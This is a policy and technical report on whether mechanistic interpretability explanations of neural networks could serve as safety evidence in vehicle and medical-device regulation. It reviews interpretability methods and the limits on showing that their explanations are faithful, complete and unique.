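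The developer tries to shrink both hazardous groups. It addresses known hazards by improving the function or narrowing the operational design domain, then tests whether the change worked. It must also search for unknown hazards, using long drives, randomised simulations and analysis of what might cause the system to make errors. It stops when it can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

ISO 21448 does not require an explanation of the network for any of these steps, but a good one could help with the search. If researchers found that the detector depended heavily on a group of neurons that responds to moving legs, the developer would know to test it on people in wheelchairs or long skirts. The test results would go into the safety case, whether or not anyone mentioned the neurons.

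ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this kind of thinking to AI. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue more quickly than a full standard. The developer starts with safety requirements for the whole vehicle, uses them to set requirements for each AI element, and then works through data, design, testing and monitoring. The developer then produces an assurance argument for the particular project, explaining why the evidence shows that the AI element is safe enough in this vehicle.

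An invented calculation shows how this might work for the pedestrian detector. A vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. It takes half a second to react and then slows by 6 metres per second every second. To stop, it needs:

13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² ÷ (2 × 6) ≈ 23 metres

The detector therefore has to report a person in the road while the vehicle is still more than 23 metres away. Suppose the camera gives it three frames to do so, and in tests it misses a person in 5% of frames. If the misses were independent, it would miss about one pedestrian in 8,000 (0.05³) in all three frames. But misses can be correlated, because a dark coat that makes a person hard to detect in the first frame is still dark in the third. In the worst case, the detector misses the same people in every frame, so it fails to report one pedestrian in 20.

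The developer's argument thus depends on why the network misses people as well as how often. The obvious way to find out is to test on video instead of single images. An account of the network's parts might also show whether something like a person's clothing causes the misses to occur together. ISO/PAS 8800 treats explainability as one of several properties of an AI element, along with robustness, that can affect safety. Since the argument is specific to the project, the developer has to work out which properties the argument needs and how to demonstrate them.

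### What the UN has not settled

The World Forum has a separate working group on AI, whose members are writing a reference document for regulated safety systems in vehicles. They have had to deal with an old disagreement about how to treat AI. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) records that the French expert at a 2022 session described transparency as the basis for trust in AI, while a Russian expert had argued for treating AI as software, and so as a design feature for which the UN should write no design requirements. Technology-neutral rules are closer to the Russian position, since a regulator that requires only safe driving has no reason to ask how the network achieves it.

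By April 2026 the UN group had catalogued 23 risks by stage of an AI system's life, including "blackbox behaviour", poisoned data, inadequate test coverage, and real-world changes that make the training data outdated. For each risk, the group listed standards and frameworks for managing it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, these include the EU's AI Act, ISO/PAS 8800 and a framework from the US standards institute NIST. The group has therefore recognised opacity as a safety problem but has not prescribed a remedy of its own.

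The version that went to the World Forum in June added risks for the whole system, including insufficient documentation and traceability, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*. The Forum gave the group another year to prepare a formal document, due in June 2027. In July the group's chairs backed a refresh of the draft to address "structural shortcomings", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs lists headings for a planned part on managing AI risks, including "confidence through multiple sources of evidence" and assurance arguments. A module-level explanation could easily be one of those sources, though explainability has no heading of its own.

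In October 2026 the Netherlands presented the group with a different idea, an AI management system, meant to regulate AI through the organisation that makes it. Manufacturers would set up procedures for handling data, developing and testing models, controlling changes and monitoring vehicles in use, modelled on the management systems they already need for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. The Dutch expect this to avoid special AI tests for each product and a new approval each time a manufacturer updates a model.

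Under the Dutch proposal, an auditor would check whether the company has a sound procedure for finding shortcuts, and might never look at the pedestrian detector. A manufacturer could include interpretability research in that procedure for its own engineers to use, and no official would have to decide whether the explanation was right. That would suit an authority without interpretability specialists, but good procedures do not guarantee a good network. The Alliance raised the same objection to the safety management rules, arguing that regulating a process "does not itself establish a safety performance floor".

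Japan's paper of October 2026 concerns end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to the driving decision. Japan sees benefits in these systems, including more flexible responses to traffic and less dependence on detailed maps. It is also concerned that they are black boxes, because people can see little of how the system decides, may be unable to reproduce what it did, and have trouble finding the root cause of an accident. Japan proposes to identify the issues, discuss them along with possible requirements specific to end-to-end systems, and then draft amendments.

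An engineer can test a separate pedestrian detector by feeding it images and counting the people it misses. An end-to-end driving network may not have a separate detector. It may slow down for pedestrians without ever producing an output that means "person", so the engineer can observe only the driving. To assess the part that recognises people, someone would first have to find it inside the network, which is what interpretability researchers try to do. If vehicle regulators ever ask for an account of internal parts, they will most likely start with end-to-end systems.

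GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafters expect to amend Regulation No. 185 in at least two rounds. The group in charge is due to hold its first session in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, with the safety case provisions on the agenda.

British officials have asked whether authorities should approve a driving system separately from any vehicle, as they already do with tyres and lamps. A supplier would then not have to repeat the same assessment for every carmaker it sells to. But the officials warn in their paper that companies might withhold information from one another. Studying the modules of a pedestrian detector requires its weights, which a carmaker that buys the detector from a supplier may not have.

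### The United States and China

American law leaves less room to require an explanation in the safety standards themselves. Federal vehicle safety standards must be objective, so that a manufacturer can tell whether its vehicle complies. The Alliance argues that a duty to write a safety case fails this test because it concerns documents rather than vehicle performance. A duty to explain a network would fail for the same reason. The Alliance suggests that NHTSA could instead put documentation duties in an ordinary regulation and check compliance by audit.

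The United States currently has no federal safety rule specific to automated driving systems, and Sidley thinks it "almost certainly" will not copy the UN text into its regulations. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it opened a docket for public comments, which it plans to close a year later. The fifteen possible chapters include ones on the safety case, safety management, and verification and validation with advanced testing methods. None is about AI models or explaining them, although a commenter could propose that the safety case chapter cover evidence from inside a network.

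The agency learns about failures mainly through crash reports, which it has required from companies since 2021. Consumer Reports wants these reports to include the miles each system has driven, because crash counts mean little without them. It also worries that American safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" if nobody independent checks them. This worry is especially relevant to module-level explanations, because a company could publish an appealing explanation of neurons that recognise pedestrians, and few readers would have the weights, tools or training to contradict it.

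China has moved faster to binding rules. Its mandatory standard GB 44721-2026, published on 30 July 2026, applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In January the Chinese delegate told the UN drafters that the national rules built on the global text but added more detailed provisions. One of these, like the UN's qualitative rules, sets requirements for what the vehicle does. In vehicles that may hand control back to a person, the system must bring the vehicle to a state of minimal risk by itself if that person fails to take over, and it must be able to change lanes to do so.

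### Room for an explanation in the file

The UN framework does not appear to require manufacturers to explain a network's parts. The Alliance objected at length to the documents that manufacturers would have to write for the safety case. Its chapter on the safety case did not mention a duty to explain a trained network, which would have been a heavier burden than most of those it complained about. Japan's request to discuss the black box would also be odd if Regulation No. 185 already required manufacturers to explain it. The EU's AI Act does not add such a requirement, because most of its duties for high-risk systems do not apply directly to vehicles, though the European Commission has to take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

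Premise 1 nonetheless holds more firmly for automated vehicles than for medical devices. The safety case is designed to combine different kinds of evidence, so a manufacturer could cite a module-level explanation to support a claim, such as that the pedestrian detector does not depend on the colour of a person's clothes. It could also use one to support its simulations, by showing that simulated pedestrians activate the same parts of the network as real ones.

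An assessor who received such an explanation might not know how to use it. The Alliance, which has an interest in lighter review, maintains that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft proposes. The draft also did not specify what qualifications an independent reviewer needs. The UN's experts are preparing a guidance document to help manufacturers and authorities apply the rules consistently, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) mentions guidance on evidence. The guidance document would be the natural place to set out what a good explanation must contain.

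American manufacturers also have a reason not to write one. The Alliance fears that people who sue a carmaker could obtain its safety case and use the company's own analyses against it. If a manufacturer finds that its detector detects wheelchairs poorly and records this in a module-level explanation, a court may one day read it. The manufacturer would have a good answer if it had fixed the weakness, but if it had judged the risk acceptable and sold the vehicle anyway, it might have to defend that decision in court.

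## What a module-level explanation is and how researchers obtain one

A manufacturer that wanted to put a module-level explanation in its file, despite the legal risk, would first have to produce one. Researchers have several methods, including one that produces a diagram of about two dozen parts and another that produces a list of 16,000 parts. The evidence needed to show that an explanation is accurate and nearly complete (premise 2) depends on the method.

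### Parts, activities and organisation

Philosophers of science have long studied how biologists explain living things by their mechanisms, and Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* applies their account to neural networks. To explain how the heart pumps, a physiologist names its parts, says what each one does, and describes how they are arranged to move blood together. A module-level explanation must do the same for the parts of a network.

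Kästner and Crook want researchers to study neural networks as biologists study organisms. Researchers would break a behaviour down into simpler functions (decomposition), assign each function to a part of the network (localisation) and, where possible, build a copy from the parts to see whether it behaves like the original (recomposition).

A part of a network is a module only if somebody can state its function in a way that holds for many inputs, and if changing its activity changes the behaviour that the statement predicts and little else. Dividing a network into arbitrary slices, such as every tenth neuron, does not explain it, just as cutting a heart into cubes does not explain how it pumps. Barez and colleagues set a similar condition for what they call a feature, whose activity must both predict a concept and have a causal effect on behaviour related to it.

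Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes single neurons poor modules even though researchers wouldn't have to search for them. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that attention heads have the same problem. Attention heads are the parts that move information between input positions in a transformer, the design behind language models and many newer image models.

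One likely reason is that networks have to represent more things than they have neurons. Suppose a network has only two neurons, A and B, to represent a lung edge, a chest tube and a hospital's lettering. It could switch on A for a tube, B for lettering, and both for a lung edge. Each neuron then responds to two unrelated things, and an X-ray with both a tube and lettering switches on the same neurons as one with a lung edge. This does little harm as long as tubes and lettering rarely appear together. Researchers call this way of sharing neurons superposition. Barez and colleagues caution that it remains a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can acquire several meanings in other ways.

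*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, also points out that a mechanistic explanation applies only to a particular behaviour and set of examples. If researchers worked out how the X-ray network detects a collapsed lung in adults, they would have to check separately whether it detects one the same way in children. Regulators should find this familiar, because they approve a product only for its intended use.

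### Accounts that fall short

A heatmap highlights the regions of an image that influenced the output, and a feature-importance score ranks inputs such as age by their influence, but neither describes what happens between the input and the output. If a heatmap of a chest X-ray highlights an area near the top of the lung, the network might be responding to the edge of the lung or to a chest tube in the same place. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) describes the same limitation in heatmaps of tissue slides, which show the regions that mattered but not which tissue features were responsible.

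Kästner and Crook describe how the image model CLIP would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. A heatmap could highlight the label but would not explain why the label outweighed the apple. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding made the mistake easy to explain and let them predict others like it.

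A diagram of separately built software blocks describes parts and their organisation. In many automated vehicles, separate programs detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path. Developers chose the boundaries between these programs and can test each one separately. By contrast, training creates the modules inside a network, and they may span several layers.

As a compromise, developers can choose and name a set of concepts, then build a concept bottleneck model, which has to express its input in terms of those concepts before it gives an answer. But Barez and colleagues warn that such a model loses accuracy if the developers leave out a concept it needs, and that newer versions regain the accuracy by letting unnamed information through.

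Some driving models can also write out reasons for what they do. These reasons are another output of the network, so someone still has to check them against what happened inside it. Models may describe their own workings less accurately than their fluency suggests. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models were no better at predicting their own "temperature", a setting that controls how random their answers are, than at predicting that of other models.

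### Swapping activity and finding circuits

Activation patching, the basic experiment of the field, requires two inputs that differ in one respect, such as X-rays of the same patient before and after a lung collapsed. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the activity of one part with that part's values from the other input, and measures how much the output changes. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes this procedure and introduces a software toolkit for this work.

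In an invented example, the network gives the collapsed lung a score of 0.90 and the healthy one 0.10. The researcher runs it on the collapsed lung again, but gives one group of neurons the activity they had on the healthy lung. The score falls to 0.30. The share of the difference that passes through this group is:

(0.90 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 75%

The shares of different parts need not add up to 100%, because one part may take over when the researcher disables another.

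Once researchers know which parts matter, they can trace the connections between them to find a circuit, a small portion of the network whose parts together produce one behaviour. An early and famous circuit in the image network InceptionV1 detects curves. Kästner and Crook recount how Olah and colleagues sorted the neurons of the first five layers into families, followed the connections backwards from the curve detectors, and found that the network detects short lines first, then longer lines and rough curves, and finally curves. They tested the detectors on photographs and artificial images. One of the researchers then set the weights of a small network by hand to follow the same steps, and it responded to images much as the original did. A few sentences are enough to describe the circuit, although it has about 50,000 parameters.

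*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2023) traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, predicts that John is giving a drink to Mary rather than to himself in a sentence that mentions them both. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and reproduces about 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Both circuits took a team of specialists a great deal of manual work to find, and each covers one narrow skill.

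Much of the search is now automatic. Patching every connection separately would require thousands of runs, so researchers estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each part's activity:

effect of a part ≈ gradient × change in the part's activity

According to *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025), this reduces the work to two forward runs of the network and one backward run. To judge the circuit, researchers switch off everything outside it and check whether the behaviour persists. They still have to work out what each part does, because the search returns only a list of parts and connections.

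### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If the natural modules are mixtures of neurons, researchers have to separate the mixtures. The most popular tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a smaller network that they train on the original network's activity. It represents that activity as a combination of a few units from a long list.

*SCALE* (2026), a study of cancer tissue slides, is typical. An existing pathology network describes each small tile of a slide with 1,536 numbers, which nobody can read. The autoencoder converts these into 12,288 units, most of which should be zero for any given tile, and then tries to reconstruct the original 1,536 numbers from them. Training minimises:

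‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the unit activities)

x is the original activity and x̂ is the reconstruction, so the first term penalises errors. The second term penalises using many units, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. In newer versions, researchers keep the k most active units and set the rest to zero.

The units come without names. To name one, a researcher looks at the images that activate it most and identifies what they have in common. A radiologist who spent ten seconds on each of ten X-rays for each of 16,384 units would need about 455 hours, or eleven working weeks. Most researchers therefore use a language model to write the descriptions.

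The result is a dictionary of thousands of units, some with convincing names. In the philosophers' terms, it lists parts and perhaps their activities, but not their organisation. It also covers only one place in the network, usually the output of a single layer.

Transcoders partly fill this gap. An autoencoder reconstructs the activity it receives, while a transcoder takes a layer's input and predicts that layer's output. The transcoder's units therefore describe a step in the computation.

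### Attribution graphs

Researchers can replace the original layers with transcoders and then draw an attribution graph for a single input. Each node is an active unit, and each arrow shows how much one unit contributes to another on the way to the output. Researchers then remove the weak arrows so that a person can read the graph.

An attribution graph shows parts and their organisation for only one input, so researchers have to compare many graphs to explain a general behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) drew such graphs for the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku and felt they gained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

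Barez and colleagues point out that most circuit methods can explain only one token (roughly a word) of a language model's output at a time. This seriously limits their use for a chatbot that writes pages of text, but it would matter much less for the X-ray software, which gives each image a single score.

### Taking the weights apart, or training fewer of them

An autoencoder describes a network's activity rather than the weights that produce it, so some researchers try to split the weights directly. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) look for components that add up exactly to the original weights, so that nothing is left over. Each component should also be as simple as possible, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input. They demonstrated the method on toy networks with known mechanisms, which are far smaller than the networks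 used in hospitals or cars.

A developer can also train a network to be easier to explain. In an ordinary network, nearly every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced almost all the weights of small language models to be zero during training, so each neuron kept only a few connections. The circuits they found for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation mark with the right character, were about sixteen times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

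Barez and colleagues note that sparsity reduces accuracy, though a larger network can make up for the loss. Because the explanation applies to the sparse network, a manufacturer would also have to sell that network and put it through all the clinical tests or test drives, even if the company already had a more accurate one.

### When an explanation matches a network

Causal abstraction gives a precise meaning to the claim that a short explanation describes a large network. The researcher writes the explanation as a small model with a few variables and matches each variable to a part of the network. The small model is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part.

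The usual test is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a prediction attached. The researcher takes a base input and a source input, copies the chosen part's activity from the source run into the base run, and compares the result with what the small model predicts for the same swap. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama reasons about things that come in cycles, defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of pairs that pass:

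IIA = (number of pairs where N(b, h ← h(s)) = A(b, V ← V(s))) ÷ (number of pairs)

N is the network, A is the small model, b is the base input and s is the source input. V is a variable in the small model, and h is the part of the network that supposedly represents it.

Take the invented explanation of the X-ray software, in which the network flags an image if it contains both a lung edge and a dark area without lung markings. A researcher believes that a certain group of neurons represents the lung edge, and swaps that group's activity between four pairs of images:

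| Base image contains | Source image contains | Prediction after the swap | Network after the swap | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark area | Edge | Flag | Flag | Yes |
| Edge and dark area | Neither | No flag | No flag | Yes |
| Edge | Neither | No flag | No flag | Yes |
| Dark area | Edge and dark area | Flag | No flag | No |

The accuracy is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. But the network would not have flagged the base image in the third row anyway, so this pair would pass even if the neurons did nothing. Without this pair, the accuracy is 67%. The accuracy depends on which pairs the researcher chooses, so an assessor would need to see them.

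### Radiology and pathology

Researchers have begun to apply these methods, mostly sparse autoencoders, to medical images. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed results for chest X-rays in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 units on the activity of the middle layer of MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts radiology reports.

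GPT-4o, a language model, wrote a description of almost every unit, each based on 50 examples. Bouzid and colleagues then tested each description by having a language model use it to predict whether the unit would be active on up to 200 new examples. They scored the predictions from 0 to 1, where guessing would score 0.5. Only 288 units (1.8%) scored above 0.75, while 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5. GPT-4o read up to about four million examples in all, and the team kept the dictionary fairly small partly to keep that number down.

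One of the best descriptions, for the placement or removal of a chest tube, scored 0.96. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with such a tube, so a network that relied on tubes to detect a collapsed lung would do well on patients already receiving treatment and badly on those who needed it. An assessor would want to know about such a unit. However, GPT-4o received only text, not the X-rays, so its description may not capture what the unit responds to in an image. The team had mixed success when it turned units up or down to change the reports.

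MAIRA-2 writes reports, while the X-ray software only sorts images. Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) come closer to that software in *CXR-LanIC* by studying a classifier. They trained 100 transcoders with 15,000 units each and reduced the resulting 1.5 million candidate patterns to about 5,000, although elsewhere in the paper they put the number at 500 to 1,000. Each diagnosis rests on 20 to 50 patterns. The researchers had not yet named the patterns or asked radiologists to check them. Their transcoders also receive the radiologist's written report as an input, which a triage program would not have, and their five diagnoses do not include collapsed lung.

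In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on MedCLIP, a model that links chest X-rays with reports. They found the autoencoders' units easier to interpret than MedCLIP's own.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) used the most images of these studies, 909,873 from 1,844 CT and MRI scans. Its main result is that ten units recover up to 87.8% of a network's performance at recognising anatomy. Performance was measured as how often the network ranks an image with a given structure above one without it. Random guessing would score 50%, the full network scores about 91%, and ten units score about 80%, so the ten units recover nearly three-quarters of the improvement over chance.

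Wesp and colleagues also included an untrained network with random weights. Their autoencoders also reconstructed this network's activity well, in some cases accounting for over 90% of the variation. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce a network's activity closely without finding anything meaningful in it. The scans showed normal anatomy with no disease, and no medical expert evaluated the units.

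*Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026) describes a similar tool for pathologists who grade prostate cancer. *Mammo-SAE* (2025), which studies breast X-rays, names units and also tests which ones the predictions depend on. It switches off either the units most associated with a finding or all the others, then checks how the prediction changes. This kind of experiment could reveal that a model relies on a shortcut.

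No published study seems to trace a full circuit in a chest X-ray classifier. The medical work so far consists mainly of parts lists.

### Driving

Few studies examine the internals of driving networks. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, knew of no earlier attempt to find concepts in end-to-end driving models. Three months later, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, also believed their work was the first.

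Motzkus and Bernhard examined two models that propose many possible paths and score each one. For one of the models, GTRS, they trained an autoencoder with 256 units on the activity just before the scoring step, then grouped units that tend to be active together. Some groups respond to intersections and lane markings, and others to a car ahead. They then traced how the units affect the model's separate scores, such as those for collisions, progress and traffic lights.

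They found that a unit for "car ahead" also influences the traffic-light score. Cars often line up at red lights, so the model has apparently learned to treat a car ahead as a sign of a traffic light. An engineer who knew this could test the vehicle at a red light on an empty road. They also found that removing the rear camera from the other model, iPAD, did not change its units' activity. This is alarming, though an engineer could also have found it by covering the camera and watching the output.

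They also switched off three units that seemed to do harm and measured the driving again, on scales from 0 to 1:

| Measure | With all units | With three units off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Traffic-light compliance | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |

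The model drove more safely and more slowly. The fair baseline for its overall score is the original model's 0.524 without an autoencoder, so the real gain is about 0.07.

Completeness is hard to measure. The chosen autoencoder accounted for 99.5% of the variation in the model's activity, yet inserting it lowered the driving score by about 5%. A version half the size accounted for 98% and lowered the score by a fifth. An explanation that covers nearly all of a network's activity may therefore cover much less of its behaviour. Motzkus and Bernhard do not expect to name every unit, and say that a full dictionary is generally not feasible.

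Gagvani and colleagues built a small planner that uses one front camera, the vehicle's recent motion and an instruction to go left, right or straight. They trained autoencoders on the planner's internal activity and found four groups of units. They could identify the instruction from these groups with 98.3% accuracy, but the instruction is one of the planner's inputs, which makes the result less impressive. The camera image, alone or with the other inputs, accounted for only about a third of the variation in the units.

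Their test with edited images is more relevant to safety. They used an image-editing model to turn green lights red, or to add stop signs and pedestrians, and recorded which units responded. They then turned up each of these units by hand to see whether the planner braked as expected. The direction was right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation between a unit's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.17, so one explains about 3% of the variation in the other. No vehicle followed the planner's proposed paths in any of the tests, so the results do not show how the planner would behave once its own decisions changed what the camera saw.

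Vision-language-action models combine images and language to control a machine. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found internal directions in these models for concepts such as speed and used them to control a robot arm. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) still calls the field "significantly underexplored".

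There appears to be no module-level study of the pedestrian detector itself. The closest work is by Gagvani and colleagues, who added pedestrians to street scenes, but their planner does not report people as a separate output. The medical and driving studies all use research models whose weights the researchers had. Neurocareai keeps its algorithm secret, so only the company or someone it pays could write a module-level explanation of CXRDetectAI.

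## How far a module-level explanation can be shown to be accurate

The medical and driving studies mostly produced lists of parts, with limited evidence that the lists were right. Premise 2 requires an explanation to be faithful and complete. An assessor would also want tests that contradictory explanations can't all pass, because otherwise a manufacturer could file whichever one looks best. Finally, a second analyst should get the same answer from the same network, or the assessor has no reason to prefer the first analyst's answer.

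| Property | What the assessor wants to know | Usual measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does the network work the way the explanation describes? | Change a part and compare the result with the prediction |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? | Switch off everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour remains |
| Uniqueness | Would a contradictory explanation pass the same tests? | Search for alternatives and count those that pass |
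| Repeatability | Would another analyst or another run give the same answer? | Repeat the analysis and measure the overlap |

Researchers often use "faithfulness" for the completeness measurement too, so an assessor has to check which one a reported score refers to.

### Readable names and misleading interventions

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested the names of autoencoder units with the same kind of prediction test as the MAIRA-2 study. They used Pythia, a family of language models, and copies of the same models with random weights. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the random copies scored about as well as the trained one. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a good score doesn't show that a unit reflects something the network learned.

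The autoencoders still captured a difference between the trained models and the random copies that the readability score did not show. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words each unit responded to. In the trained models, units in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the random copies most units responded to one word or a few at every depth.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper recommends also running every interpretability analysis on a randomised copy of the network, much as a drug trial includes a placebo. This check would cost the maker of the X-ray software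 little, and an assessor could reasonably insist on it. But the paper calls it "a low bar", since an explanation can do better than one from the randomised copy and still be wrong.

Intervening on the network is a stronger test than reading descriptions, but it can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a toy network that copies a number from its input to its output. The network has three internal neurons. The first and third receive the number, and the second is always zero. The output is the third neuron plus twice the second, so the number reaches the output through the third neuron, and the first has no effect.

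Suppose a researcher suspects that a mixture of the first two neurons holds the number instead. The researcher runs the network on 1, which gives the activities (1, 0, 1), and then replaces the mixture with its value from a run on 5. The activities become (3, 2, 1), and the output is:

0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5

The output changes exactly as it would if the mixture held the number, but the intervention has switched on the second neuron, which the network never uses.

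Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small when it predicted which of two people receives a drink. Replacing the activity along one direction in a layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, even though replacing the layer's entire activity did not reduce it at all. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction elsewhere in the model, which they considered genuine, kept nearly all its effect in the same test.

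Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks spread information over many neurons. They note that even the third neuron in the toy network fails the test of removing the part that cannot affect the output. They also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak, because the direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, while good explanations in their own work reach about 85%. An assessor would not have to settle this dispute, because it would be enough to require that an intervention changes the answer in most cases and that replacing the whole layer also has an effect.

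A newer experiment shows that even an intervention with a random control and fresh test questions can mislead. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a small language model which of two cities was a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons also reduced the preference by 24% on ten new questions, so the model appeared to store capitals in them.

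Yavuz then gave the same neurons the values they had on questions about other countries, and the preference hardly changed. Their activity was nearly the same for every question, so it could not have indicated which city was right. Similarly, switching off a module in the X-ray software could stop the software from detecting a collapsed lung even if the module's activity doesn't indicate whether a lung has collapsed. Researchers should therefore replace the module's activity with its values from other X-rays as well as switching it off.

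### How much of the behaviour an explanation covers

Researchers usually express the completeness of a circuit as a share:

share recovered = (circuit's score − score with everything off) ÷ (full network's score − score with everything off)

Suppose the X-ray network gives images of collapsed lungs an average score of 0.90, the circuit alone gives them 0.80, and the network gives them 0.10 with everything switched off. The circuit recovers 0.70 of the network's 0.80 increase, or 87.5%. But it could average this by recovering 140% on large collapses and 35% on small ones. Makou, Niu and colleagues note in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) that averages can hide failures on individual inputs. An assessor would need the percentage recovered for each kind of image, just as the FDA wants test results for each subgroup.

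The score also depends on which connections count as part of the circuit. Some researchers keep every outgoing connection of each part in the circuit, while others keep only the connections their search selected. Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A manufacturer could therefore report the same circuit as nearly perfect or poor, depending on the method it used.

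In 2025 Mueller, Geiger and colleagues introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) so that researchers could compare methods on the same models and tasks. It tests circuits of many sizes and reports two scores. The first measures how well the circuits do the task, and the second measures how closely they match the full network's behavior, including its mistakes. Assessors should prefer the second score, because a circuit that doesn't reproduce the network's mistakes can't explain them.

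Methods that use gradients to estimate each connection's effect do well on the benchmark, and Makou and colleagues report that one of them, EAP-IG, has the best average score for circuits. But in their own experiments, where models had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence, EAP-IG recovered only 2% to 15% of the accuracy of all but the smallest models. An older, slower method recovered 79% to 99% with circuits of the same size. Makou and colleagues say that EAP-IG ranks each connection separately, so the connections it selects may not join up. A high rank on the benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee that a method will work on another task, let alone on chest X-rays.

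The benchmark also tests whether a method can find the part of a network that holds a particular piece of information. Sparse autoencoder units did no better on this test than plain neurons, which is discouraging for the medical studies, since most of them rely on autoencoders.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similarly disappointing result in March 2025, after comparing several ways of detecting harmful requests from a language model's internal activity. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on that activity, was almost perfect, even on kinds of request that were not in its training data. Classifiers that used a few autoencoder units did less well on new kinds of request, and the team then gave autoencoder research a lower priority. The autoencoders had apparently lost information that was present in the network. If the same happened with the pedestrian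 detector, an engineer could read the whole list of units and find no sign of something the network uses.

### Several explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested uniqueness on a network small enough that they could list every possible circuit. It had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, and it computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of the two inputs is true. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check separately whether only the first is true and whether only the second is, and accept either.

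In a network with six hidden neurons, researchers found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each of what their neurons did. The researchers also started from algorithms and looked for them in the network, which produced another 159 perfect matches across two different algorithms. The total was about 45,700 explanations, most of which contradicted one another.

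Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations that started from a circuit rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one, and simplicity could not single one out. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. That is discouraging for the X-ray software, which looks for only two conditions, but X-rays are far more complicated than pairs of true-or-false inputs, so the result may not carry over.

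Similar findings have since appeared for larger networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a network can have several circuits that hardly overlap and are all faithful to the same behaviour. The proof assumes that the effects of individual connections roughly add up. A large network has so many combinations of connections that some must have nearly the same total effect. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 networks that all reached 100% accuracy on a task. The smallest group of parts carrying the relevant information had two members in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in the remaining one. This supports the warning by Barez and colleagues that networks with the same outputs can work differently.

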